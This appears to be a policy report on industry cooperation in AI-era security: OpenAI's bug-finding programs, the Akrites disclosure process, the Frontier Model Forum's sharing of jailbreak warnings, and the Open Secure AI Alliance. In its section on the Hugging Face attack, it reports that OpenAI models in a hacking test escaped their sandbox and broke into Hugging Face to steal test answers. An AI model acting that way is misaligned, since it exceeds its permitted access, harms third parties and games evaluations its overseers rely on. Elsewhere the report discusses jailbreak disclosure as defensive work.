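OpenAI found flaws in code that Anthropic had already searched. One was a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Anthropic may also have found it but not yet reported it, given the size of its backlog. One maintainer in Patch the Planet said that several audits and "an extensive LLM bug finding campaign" had missed some of the bugs found there, but did not say whose campaign it was.

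OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to find a flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a public hacking contest. OpenAI says five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew because of the patch. If so, several teams had probably found the same flaw or relied on it, and attackers could have done the same. Mozilla was also searching Firefox for flaws with Mythos Preview and might have found this one anyway, but perhaps not in time.

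Part of the benefit may come from using different search methods. When Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.5-Cyber to find bugs in zlib, a widely used compression library, the model built a set of fuzzers in less than a day instead of reading through the source code, as Mythos Preview had done with OpenBSD. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its experts would have needed two to three weeks. Its engineers also used OpenAI's models to look for variants of old flaws, and to run several cryptographic libraries on the same input and investigate where their results differed. A second company using the same model might also have tried these methods, so they are better evidence for the benefit of adding a second team than for that of adding a second model.

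The engineers probably mattered most. By early November maintainers had accepted 472 patches from Patch the Planet, or about 23 a week. They were patching flaws from Anthropic's own open-source scan at almost exactly the same rate, although Anthropic had reported more than twice as many. The comparison is rough because Trail of Bits works with maintainers who asked for help, and some of its fixes are not for security flaws. Maintainers of aiohttp fixed eight privately reported issues within hours, but two thirds of all the issues Trail of Bits had reported were still waiting for a patch. Even with its help, issues were being found faster than maintainers could fix them. OpenAI was therefore supplying the help with fixing flaws that Glasswing lacked most, without being a member.

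Access also widened a lot. By September, 2,000 organizations and workspaces had approval to use Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), while Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion. Rivalry cannot explain all of this, since OpenAI had opened its program before Glasswing existed. It is also unclear whether pressure from OpenAI led Anthropic to expand in June or to accept applications in October.

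Having two suppliers was useful in June, whatever the reason there were two. Ten days after the US government's order led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, OpenAI released the stronger GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved defenders. OpenAI said in *Daybreak* (2026), published the same day, that it had set up Trusted Access partnerships in the past month with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions. If OpenAI had relied on Glasswing instead of building its own programs, one order could have cut off all these defenders from the newest models.

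## Akrites, where rival developers share one disclosure process

Anthropic was paying for open-source security work together with OpenAI and Google three weeks before it announced Project Glasswing. On March 17, 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, and Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS gave $2.5 million of this. Two security groups within the foundation, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), manage the money and use it to help maintainers deal with AI-generated bug reports. The $12.5 million total was an eighth of what Anthropic later promised Glasswing's partners in credits.

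Amazon wrote on the AWS open-source blog that it acted jointly because no single company could solve the problem. Paying into a common fund also requires little trust, because no donor has to show a rival its models, code or findings. But Greg Kroah-Hartman, the Linux developer who described how Intel had kept Linux companies apart during the Meltdown embargo, said that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for open-source security teams.

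Akrites, which the foundation launched on June 25, involves a larger commitment. Members lend engineers to a shared response team that handles flaws in widely used open-source code. The founders include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, as well as banks, telecom companies and security vendors. They do not include Meta or any Chinese developer, although a model from China's Z.AI found the most flaws in Galea Curmi and Wilde's test. The foundation invites any organization that contributes engineers or money, so these developers may have chosen to stay out, but it has not explained their absence.

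### From a report to a patch

Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of both OpenSSF and Akrites, described the process to Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. It has eight steps:

1. The response team takes in reports from members, AI tools and outside finders.
2. It ranks them using lists of issues that the members define.
3. It checks the proof of concept, the tests and the suggested fix.
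4. It uses AI to merge reports of the same flaw.
5. It sets an embargo that follows the affected project's own policy.
6. Its engineers contact the maintainers and submit the patch for review.
7. It publishes the details once the embargo has ended and the maintainers have accepted the patch.
8. It measures the results and improves the automation.

The outside finders include Glasswing partners and two company-led repair programs, Chainguard's Athena and Red Hat's Lightwell. Anyone who wants help from Akrites must submit a patch with the report. This rule moves work from maintainers to finders, which makes sense because few of Glasswing's open-source findings have been patched. But it shuts out people who can find a flaw but can't fix it. Even Anthropic would have a lot of work to do first, since in November it had about 4,100 findings that outside firms had confirmed but not yet reported.

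Every report starts at TLP:RED, the strictest level of a common system for labeling sensitive information, and only the team assigned to the case can open it, according to The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws*. If each party that knows about a flaw has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, a rate CERT/CC uses as an illustration, a team of five would have about a 0.5% chance of a leak, compared with about 2% if all 20 or so founders knew. However, Robinson wants the system to handle tens of thousands of reports, and at a 0.5% leak rate, 10,000 reports would lead to about 50 leaks.

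A break-in at the shared platform could be worse, because it might expose thousands of unpatched flaws at once. The platform builds on VINCE, CERT/CC's system for coordinating disclosure. In August, Robinson told Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, that experts from member companies were coming in to audit the platform and try to break into it.

Maintainers enter the process only at step six, so they don't have to read false and duplicate reports. But they know the code best, and one had complained to Trail of Bits that AI reports usually misjudged the project's security model. A team that consults maintainers late may write a patch for something they don't consider a flaw. The response team's director, Francis Perron (2026), wrote in the mailing-list thread *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* that the team would try to involve maintainers while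 it was still developing fixes, and would use larger projects' existing reporting channels.

Another participant in that thread worried that Akrites would duplicate the distros list, a private mailing list that gives Linux distributors early access to fixes. Perron agreed with a reply that the two work at different stages, since projects contact the list only after fixing a flaw. That helps keep the list's embargoes short. They averaged about seven days for the 44 reports it received from January to July 2025, according to statistics from Openwall. Akrites will usually have to keep flaws secret for longer, because it starts before anyone has checked them. Robinson's outline also doesn't cover what happens if the embargo ends before the maintainers accept the patch.

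### When a project has no maintainer

Robinson estimates that between 16% and 40% of open-source projects are abandoned or retired but still in use. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites plans to act as "maintainer of last resort" and release the fix itself.

This plan angered some volunteers. The developer Eli Schwartz, in a message quoted by Yves-Alexis Perez (2026) in the same thread, wrote that the foundation would take over projects that didn't fix their software fast enough, after failing for 20 years to pay the people who wrote it. Schwartz had also heard that members could pay their dues in computing credits for AI models. If so, an AI developer could pay part of its dues with its own product, and those credits would do little for an unpaid maintainer.

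David Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that the last resort applies only where there is no active maintainer. That answers the charge that Akrites will replace maintainers merely for being slow, but only if "active" is clearly defined. Sebastian Pipping (2026) asked for an official definition, including how many weeks without a fix, or without any activity, would make a maintainer inactive. Perron's message the next day did not give one.

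Emily Shepherd (2026) objected that an abandoned project still has a license, which may let others copy and change the code but not release the result under the project's name. Aaron Rainbolt (2026) thought this was a quibble, because Akrites could rename its version, as the foundation had done with Valkey, a copy of the database Redis. Rainbolt pointed to cJSON, an unmaintained library in which AI had found many flaws, and argued that its users would otherwise stay vulnerable. Renaming does seem to solve the legal problem, but software that automatically downloads updates under the old name won't receive the fix until someone points it to the new one.

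The founders also promise fixes only for the latest version of an abandoned package. Many banks run older versions because upgrading might break their systems. OSERA, a related alliance for the financial industry, plans to support fixes for older versions for 12 or 24 months. In its pilot, it repaired four Java frameworks and at first released some of the fixed versions only to members, so outsiders running those older versions would have had to wait or upgrade.

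### What members pay, decide and learn

Members pay fees in one of three tiers (Associate, General or Premier), and each contributes one to ten engineers. The roughly 20 founders would therefore contribute between 20 and 200 engineers. Even the lower figure equals the size of the hypothetical team that would have added about 230 patches to Glasswing's total in five months. However, the founders' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, lets participants fund engineers instead of sending their own.

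Neither the letter nor the launch announcement gives the fees, the voting rules or the benefits of each tier. Linux Foundation projects often give top-tier members seats on a governing board, so Premier members may well have the most say. Members already influence, through the lists in step two, which reports the team handles first. Robinson gave the example of reports from Athena and Lightwell getting priority. A flaw that matters mainly to non-members could therefore wait longer.

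Akrites handles only open-source code, so OpenAI doesn't learn about flaws in Anthropic's private code through it. But competitors build products on the same open-source packages. A Google engineer who works on a flaw in one of these packages also learns about a weakness in every rival product that contains the flaw, possibly before the rival does. Under TLP:RED, that engineer may not tell anyone outside the case team, including colleagues at Google. The Linux developers' 2019 procedure similarly shares secrets with named individuals instead of their employers.

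The founders call confidentiality "non-negotiable", but neither founding document describes a penalty for breaking it. Microsoft's early-warning program, by comparison, has non-disclosure agreements and has expelled a member. Akrites may have similar contracts that it has not published.

The founders' other main promise makes secrecy harder to keep. They say they will measure success by how many systems install a patch, and will help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers strike. Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's security chief, wants fixes to reach systems before adversaries can turn disclosures into exploits. Since AI can now turn a patch into an attack in under an hour, that probably means warning some operators before publication, which would bring back the risk of leaks from a wide embargo. The founders have not explained who would get such warnings. They also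 plan to align their work with governments, but have not specified whether any agency would see unpatched flaws.

### Why rivals can join a neutral host

OpenAI could have joined Glasswing only on Anthropic's terms, which Anthropic could change at any time. The Linux Foundation has no AI model to sell or protect, so neither company has to let the other control admission. Each can send a report to the response team without giving it to a competitor's management, and can use the resulting patch without admitting that the competitor's program was better.

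Joining Akrites is also easier because members exchange bug reports instead of access to a restricted model. Akrites therefore fits Gal-Or and Ghose's assumptions much better than Glasswing does. This makes it hard to tell how much the neutral host helps attract rivals, especially since Google joined Glasswing even though a rival ran it.

Athena, which does similar work under the leadership of the security vendor Chainguard, is a partial test of whether companies will join a program that a vendor runs. SecurityWeek reports that many Akrites founders were also named as Athena members. Large companies will evidently join such a program, at least if the vendor is not a close competitor. Smaller security vendors have more to fear from a program run by another vendor. When RapidFort, which like Chainguard sells hardened open-source software, joined Akrites, it warned against fragmenting open source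 "behind proprietary walls".

FINOS, the Linux Foundation's forum for the financial industry, argues more broadly in the foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA* that separate repair programs could leave customers dependent on one supplier. It argues that fixes should come through a layer no vendor controls, and it has an interest in this because it was proposing such a layer itself.

The foundation is neutral between OpenAI and Anthropic, but less clearly neutral between its members and the maintainers. Companies supply the money and most of the engineers, and the only nonprofit among the founding members is the Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language. Maintainers can still reject patches to their own projects, but they have no announced role in deciding which flaws the team handles first.

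### What the developers keep to themselves

Membership does not include access to Mythos or OpenAI's restricted models. The founders promised engineers, expertise and money. Microsoft also offered AI technologies, but no developer committed to sharing a restricted model. The response team uses AI to merge reports and write patches, but Robinson did not name the models. Separately from Akrites, Robinson was preparing a list of bug-finding tools from a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and said maintainers would probably be offered them. Maintainers would still need an AI model to use with those tools.

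Anthropic and OpenAI have not promised to send Akrites everything they find, and both still contact maintainers directly. OpenAI's cyber lead, Clint Gibler, presented Akrites as an addition to Patch the Planet. In October, Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, which sends AI-written reports that no human has reviewed to open-source projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). A project could therefore receive reports of the same flaw from Anthropic directly and from OpenAI through Akrites. If both companies sent their full lists to the response team, it could remove these duplicates and estimate how many flaws both have missed.

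### Results and doubts so far

By mid-August, Robinson had received thousands of reports and estimated that 30% were duplicates. Merging them would spare maintainers that share of the reports. The 30% figure doesn't show how much rival developers' reports overlap, because it includes duplicates from people using the same model.

Robinson expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September and eventually to produce "dozens to hundreds of new patches a day". Even two dozen a day would be about 170 a week, more than seven times the rate at which maintainers patched flaws from Anthropic's scan. The patches could pile up as the reports did unless Akrites also finds people to review them.

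Membership has grown since the launch. HeroDevs (2026), which supports software its makers have stopped updating, joined on September 2. But Akrites does not appear to have published a count of accepted patches or confirmed that the platform opened on time. Athena was faster, and by late June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and written over 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). Maintainers may not have accepted all of those patches.

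Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which had not joined any of the new coalitions by September, told Poireault that starting and promoting such a project is much easier than carrying out disclosure at scale. He wants to see public evidence of disclosures. Robinson answered that Akrites now has the tools, the willpower and the experts. Joining also takes a larger share of the staff at a small company like VulnCheck than at Google. One engineer is a tenth of the staff at a ten-person firm, which can install the finished patches for free.

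## The Frontier Model Forum and its members-only information sharing

Akrites handles flaws in ordinary open-source software, but AI models have weaknesses of their own. For example, a technique called a jailbreak can get a model to give help its safeguards should block. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on its rivals'. The Frontier Model Forum gives rival developers a private channel for warning each other, but only if they are members.

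Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. The launch sheet Anthropic published said other organizations were welcome. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Membership* page lists only these six companies.

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that sells no AI models, but its members control it. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members, one from each member company. If the board decides on admissions, as is usual in industry associations, an applicant needs the consent of its competitors. Money is a smaller obstacle. The Forum's revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, or $500,000 per member if they paid equal shares and nobody else contributed. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but a startup might not be able to.

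### Who could meet the entry criteria

The Forum asks three things of a member:

- It has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- It has a safety record. It must publicly acknowledge the risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, have review processes that can delay or stop a release, and support outside research and testing.
- It commits to taking part in the Forum's work and helping to pay for it for at least three years.

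The first criterion would exclude few well-known developers outside the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum says that Amazon and Meta had to show in 2024 that they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models. Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), the French company Mistral and the leading Chinese developers could probably show that too.

A developer's safety record is harder to assess. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts grade nine developers by their own standards. The grades give a rough idea of which developers would meet a safety requirement for membership.

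| Developer | Score (4.3 is the highest possible) | Has it published a full safety framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, the lowest-scoring Forum member in the index | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No |

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Every Forum member has published one, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Mistral and the three Chinese developers would therefore probably fail the membership criteria on documentation alone. xAI has a framework, but the index found no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a release decision. The Forum's second criterion requires something close to such a procedure, so xAI would probably fail too, although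 it could fix this by changing its own rules.

Companies' documents don't always show what they do in practice. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai reported that it could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and had run a live emergency drill. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. They can still meet the Forum's criterion, which requires only that a safety review *may* delay a release. The membership page lists no later checks on members, whereas the Zephyr Project removes members that stop qualifying.

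The Forum has not published any applications, refusals or invitations, and none of these five developers is publicly known to have applied. Some may not want to join. According to the index, Mistral's leaders play down the severe risks the Forum exists to address, so they would have little reason to pay for three years of work on them.

### What the members agreed to share

In March 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three categories of information about risks specific to frontier AI. They had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

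| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, or harmful data that someone has slipped into a model's training material |
| Threats | Who is trying to steal or manipulate a model, and how |
| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model could help make biological weapons, attack computer networks or act on its own |

Members may use shared information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards, planning for incidents and detecting misuse. Members may use the information in training if the purpose is to close a known safety gap. For example, a company that receives jailbreak prompts may train its model to refuse them, but may not use them to make the model better at chemistry.

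These limits protect the sender's intellectual property. The narrow categories also help with antitrust compliance by keeping prices and product plans out of the conversation. The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems for both purposes, but it has not explained how they work or what happens to a member that breaks the rules. A breach could be hard to spot, since nobody can easily trace an improvement in a rival's model to one confidential warning.

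Members probably find it hardest to be open about the third category, because a company that warns its rivals about a dangerous new ability also tells them how far its research has got. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic told the other members about Mythos Preview's hacking skills before announcing the model in April 2026.

### How a warning reaches the other members

Suppose testers at OpenAI find a way of wording requests that gets the company's model to explain how to make a toxin, and they confirm that it works repeatedly. The Forum's information-sharing agreement is voluntary, so OpenAI can decide not to warn the other members.

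If OpenAI goes ahead, it sends the other members a description of the jailbreak, and perhaps the prompts, through the Forum's confidential channel. Google's safety team then tries the jailbreak on Gemini. If it works, the team can write variations, add them to its regular tests and train a filter to recognize them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on only a few examples. One warning may therefore help Google block many jailbreaks besides the one reported.

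The Forum had tried something similar before the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about them.

### What the first year achieved

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it did not describe any.

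Based on the 2025 announcement, the Future of Life Institute wrote of the agreement that "details on implementation and use are unclear", and later updates have clarified little. The Forum publishes figures for the research fund it manages, which gave $4 million to 12 recipients in one round and over $5.2 million to 11 in another, but it publishes none for information sharing. Outsiders can't check how many warnings members exchanged, how quickly recipients acted, or whether all six contributed. Some members could be free-riding unnoticed by outsiders, as Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's model predicts.

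In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called for the Forum to publish how much its members use its information-sharing channel. The jailbreaks that members share have to stay secret, but a count of them would hardly help an attacker.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum publicly released *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which describes a method for scoring jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. The method rates how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, across how many tasks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likened it to CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws. A common scale would let members send each other the worst jailbreaks first. The announcement included endorsements from executives at five members but none from Meta,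 and the Forum gave no reason.

### Whether a small circle is more candid

According to the Forum, fear of regulatory penalties and lawsuits, as well as of competitors, discourages companies from sharing information. The Forum also wants to put the people who build safeguards in direct contact without sending them too many irrelevant reports. Trust and direct contact are easier in a small group of companies working on the same problems.

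This is a plausible but weak reason for stopping at six developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably have more to fear from each other than from Mistral, yet they already share information. A seventh developer would add much to that fear only if the members trusted it less than they trust each other. Fear of regulators and lawsuits doesn't depend much on the number of members.

At CERT/CC's illustrative leak rate of one in 1,000, the chance that at least one of six members leaks a given warning is about 0.6%. Adding the five outside developers in the table would raise it to about 1.1%. But some companies are more careful than others, and a leaked jailbreak can do harm immediately because an attacker may only have to paste in the prompts. How trustworthy each newcomer is therefore matters more than how many join.

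### Weaknesses that outsiders have too

Excluding a developer from the Forum can do more harm than excluding one from a search for open-source flaws, where outsiders can install the same patch as members. Jailbreaks have no shared patch because each company has to strengthen its own safeguards. If the six members block a technique and xAI never hears of it, attackers can still use it on xAI's model, Grok. If Grok is nearly as capable as the members' models, blocking the technique mostly sends attackers to xAI.

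Non-disclosure agreements for independent researchers add to the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both reward researchers for finding jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but require them to sign such agreements. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, these do not clearly allow a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. OpenAI could pass the report to Google through the Forum, but Mistral might not be told. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 explicitly lets researchers tell other affected companies.

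But a company that learns of a weakness may not fix it. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that Gleave runs, tested the safeguards of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Google helped found the Forum, so membership had not been enough to protect Gemini.

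Four models are too few to measure the effect of membership. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, apparently writing about the same test, say that combinations of simple, publicly available techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide variety of harmful requests, in two of the four models. Because these techniques were already public, Google and xAI could have learned about them without a confidential warning.

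xAI had also received a direct warning about an earlier jailbreak. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. xAI may have fixed the problem without replying. If it ignored the report, sending it more reports would achieve little. Admitting it to the Forum might help more, if that meant a named contact at xAI and regular meetings with safety staff at other companies who would ask what had happened.

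### The plan to include non-members

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this. In September, its *Publications* page listed neither a pilot nor a new member. The Forum has not announced a pilot, though it may be running one.

The legal form of the information-sharing arrangement should not be much of an obstacle to including xAI. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that the arrangement is a voluntary side agreement among the members (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The Forum could presumably let xAI sign a version of it without getting a board seat. It could also begin by sharing only information about jailbreaks and hold back the more sensitive warnings about new capabilities.

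Other channels could eventually reach outsiders, but they are not ready. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed a government-led center where AI companies could exchange warnings. A CISA official said in February 2026 that there was no timeline for it, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute. In July researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC for coordination. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers choose to respond.

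Meserole urged Congress to build on existing channels because that would be faster than creating new institutions. The argument is reasonable, although Meserole runs one of those channels. Relying on existing channels also means that outside developers have to wait until the Forum admits them.

### Sharing evidence against competitors

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026).

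The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which might look like ordinary heavy use. The pattern appears only when someone compares many accounts. If the operators also use ChatGPT and Gemini, each company sees only part of it. The companies could look for matches by comparing account details, network addresses and hashes of prompts.

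The security argument is that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* brief gives the example of coding skills that could be used in cyberattacks. If the copy is an open-weight model, anyone can run it and no company can cut off an attacker. Distillation also shortens the time defenders have to prepare. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Meserole testified that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation. Nobody has shown how much of that change distillation caused.

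The cooperation can be justified just as easily on commercial grounds. According to The Star, US officials estimate that unauthorized distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* presented the cooperation as a defense of prices against cheaper Chinese models. The Star also notes that some developers let outsiders distill their models to build products that don't compete with them. This distinction is based more on competition than on danger, since a product that doesn't compete can also lack safeguards.

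The safety and commercial motives are probably both real, and the same evidence serves both. The Forum's rules allow members to use shared information about threats only for safety and security. A member could therefore use it to block a fraudulent account to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but not to protect revenue, even though the action would be the same.

The cooperation seems to have been limited. Just Security quotes Meserole as saying that, because of antitrust law, members had to be cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. The White House promised in April to promote wider sharing among US developers, according to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). The White House science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, has since said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's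 Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. If he is right, neither the Forum nor Anthropic's defenses prevented it.

### What Chinese developers could be told

Members have a good reason to keep DeepSeek out of the exchange about distillation, because a list of warning signs would help it avoid detection. They have less reason to withhold warnings about jailbreaks, which a Chinese company could use to protect its chatbot, just as xAI could. The benefit would be smaller for open-weight models, because users can cheaply retrain a downloaded copy to stop refusing requests, and may then not need a jailbreak.

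Early warnings about dangerous capabilities could be more useful to an open-weight developer, because it can decide not to release a model that might help make a biological weapon but can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Such warnings would also reveal to a foreign rival, and perhaps its government, what the newest American models can do. China's vulnerability reporting rule, which led Microsoft to restrict its own warnings, gives members another reason to worry. US export controls may forbid some of this sharing, and Meserole asked for clearer guidance on them.

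Chinese developers can still read what the Forum publishes, which by September included 18 issue briefs and five technical reports on subjects such as testing models for biological risks. Anyone may also comment on the jailbreak framework until December 21. But developers cannot learn from general advice which jailbreaks currently work on their own models.

The Forum's members also miss information. Chinese rules require AI services to report unlawful content and misuse by their users to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute. The rules are mainly meant to control content, but some of the reports may describe attempts at serious misuse that attackers could repeat on American models. The members have no regular way to learn about these attempts.

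## The Open Secure AI Alliance, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not join

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026. Its members share open tools for securing software and AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other programs, and campaign for open-weight models. SpaceXAI and Mistral belong to the alliance but not to the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which helped found the Forum, have not joined the alliance.

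The alliance began with 37 members, including Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, SpaceXAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Eight days later it had more than 120, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Amazon was one of the newcomers. The list in Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* has since grown to 122 names, including all 37 founders. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list, although it includes Wiz, a security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025.

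Nvidia led the alliance for only five weeks. On September 2 it moved to the Linux Foundation, which also hosts Akrites, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had still not joined by then, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*.

### The attack on Hugging Face

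In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced for the test. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible.

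Hugging Face's investigators had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. These models included Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log did not have to leave the company.

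Nvidia used the incident as its main example when it launched the alliance six days after OpenAI's admission. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) went further, stating that the defenders could analyze the attack and repair the damage "only because of their access to open models".

Hugging Face, the victim, gives a more modest account. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a faster investigation, not one that would otherwise have been impossible. It advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own computers before an attack, and adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

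### Why each developer stayed out

No public statement shows whether Nvidia invited OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or whether any of them refused. The best clues come from *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed it three days before the alliance's launch. Google and OpenAI added their names over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

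On the day the alliance launched, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's views in *Our position on open-weights models*. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, and said Anthropic had never called for a ban. But he disputed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The alliance's founding statement makes much the same case as the letter, so by joining, Anthropic would have been campaigning for claims it had just rejected. Amodei did not mention the alliance, but his objections are a good reason to think Anthropic would have stayed out even if Nvidia had invited it.

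OpenAI's reason for not joining is less clear. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing doubts about open models, yet OpenAI signed the letter. OpenAI may have had a simpler reason to stay out, though this is a guess: the alliance was using an attack by OpenAI's own models as its main example while OpenAI was still investigating it.

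Google's absence is harder to explain, because it signed the letter and had no part in the attack. Its reason may be commercial. Axios pointed out that closed-model developers earn money by selling access to models only they control, while Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips. Google also makes AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, but so does Amazon, which joined. Meta signed the letter on the first day and is not a member either, so supporting open weights was evidently not enough for a company to become a member.

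The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face* reported, without giving a source, that Z.ai had not been invited. Politics would be a plausible reason. Nvidia addressed its founding statement to "the United States and its partners", and the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese models. Having a Chinese AI developer as a member would have made the alliance's lobbying harder. The alliance does not exclude all Chinese companies, though, since the computer maker Lenovo is on the list.

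OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are willing to work with Nvidia on security. All four companies joined the Coalition for Secure AI in 2024, according to DailyAI's *Big Tech AI names join the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)* (2024), and all four are in Akrites. The Open Secure AI Alliance has had the same host as Akrites since September, so the lack of a neutral host can't explain why the three still haven't joined. The alliance's combination of technical work with a policy campaign is a more likely obstacle, at least for Anthropic.

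If so, the alliance could move its lobbying to a separate body and let developers join only the technical work. Moving to the Linux Foundation did not separate the two. The foundation had itself signed the letter, and the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still invites members to help shape guidance for policymakers.

### Tools that no provider can withhold

The alliance mainly argues that defenders shouldn't depend on a model that someone else can switch off. Hugging Face lost the use of closed models because of their safeguards. Anthropic's customers lost Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June because of a government order.

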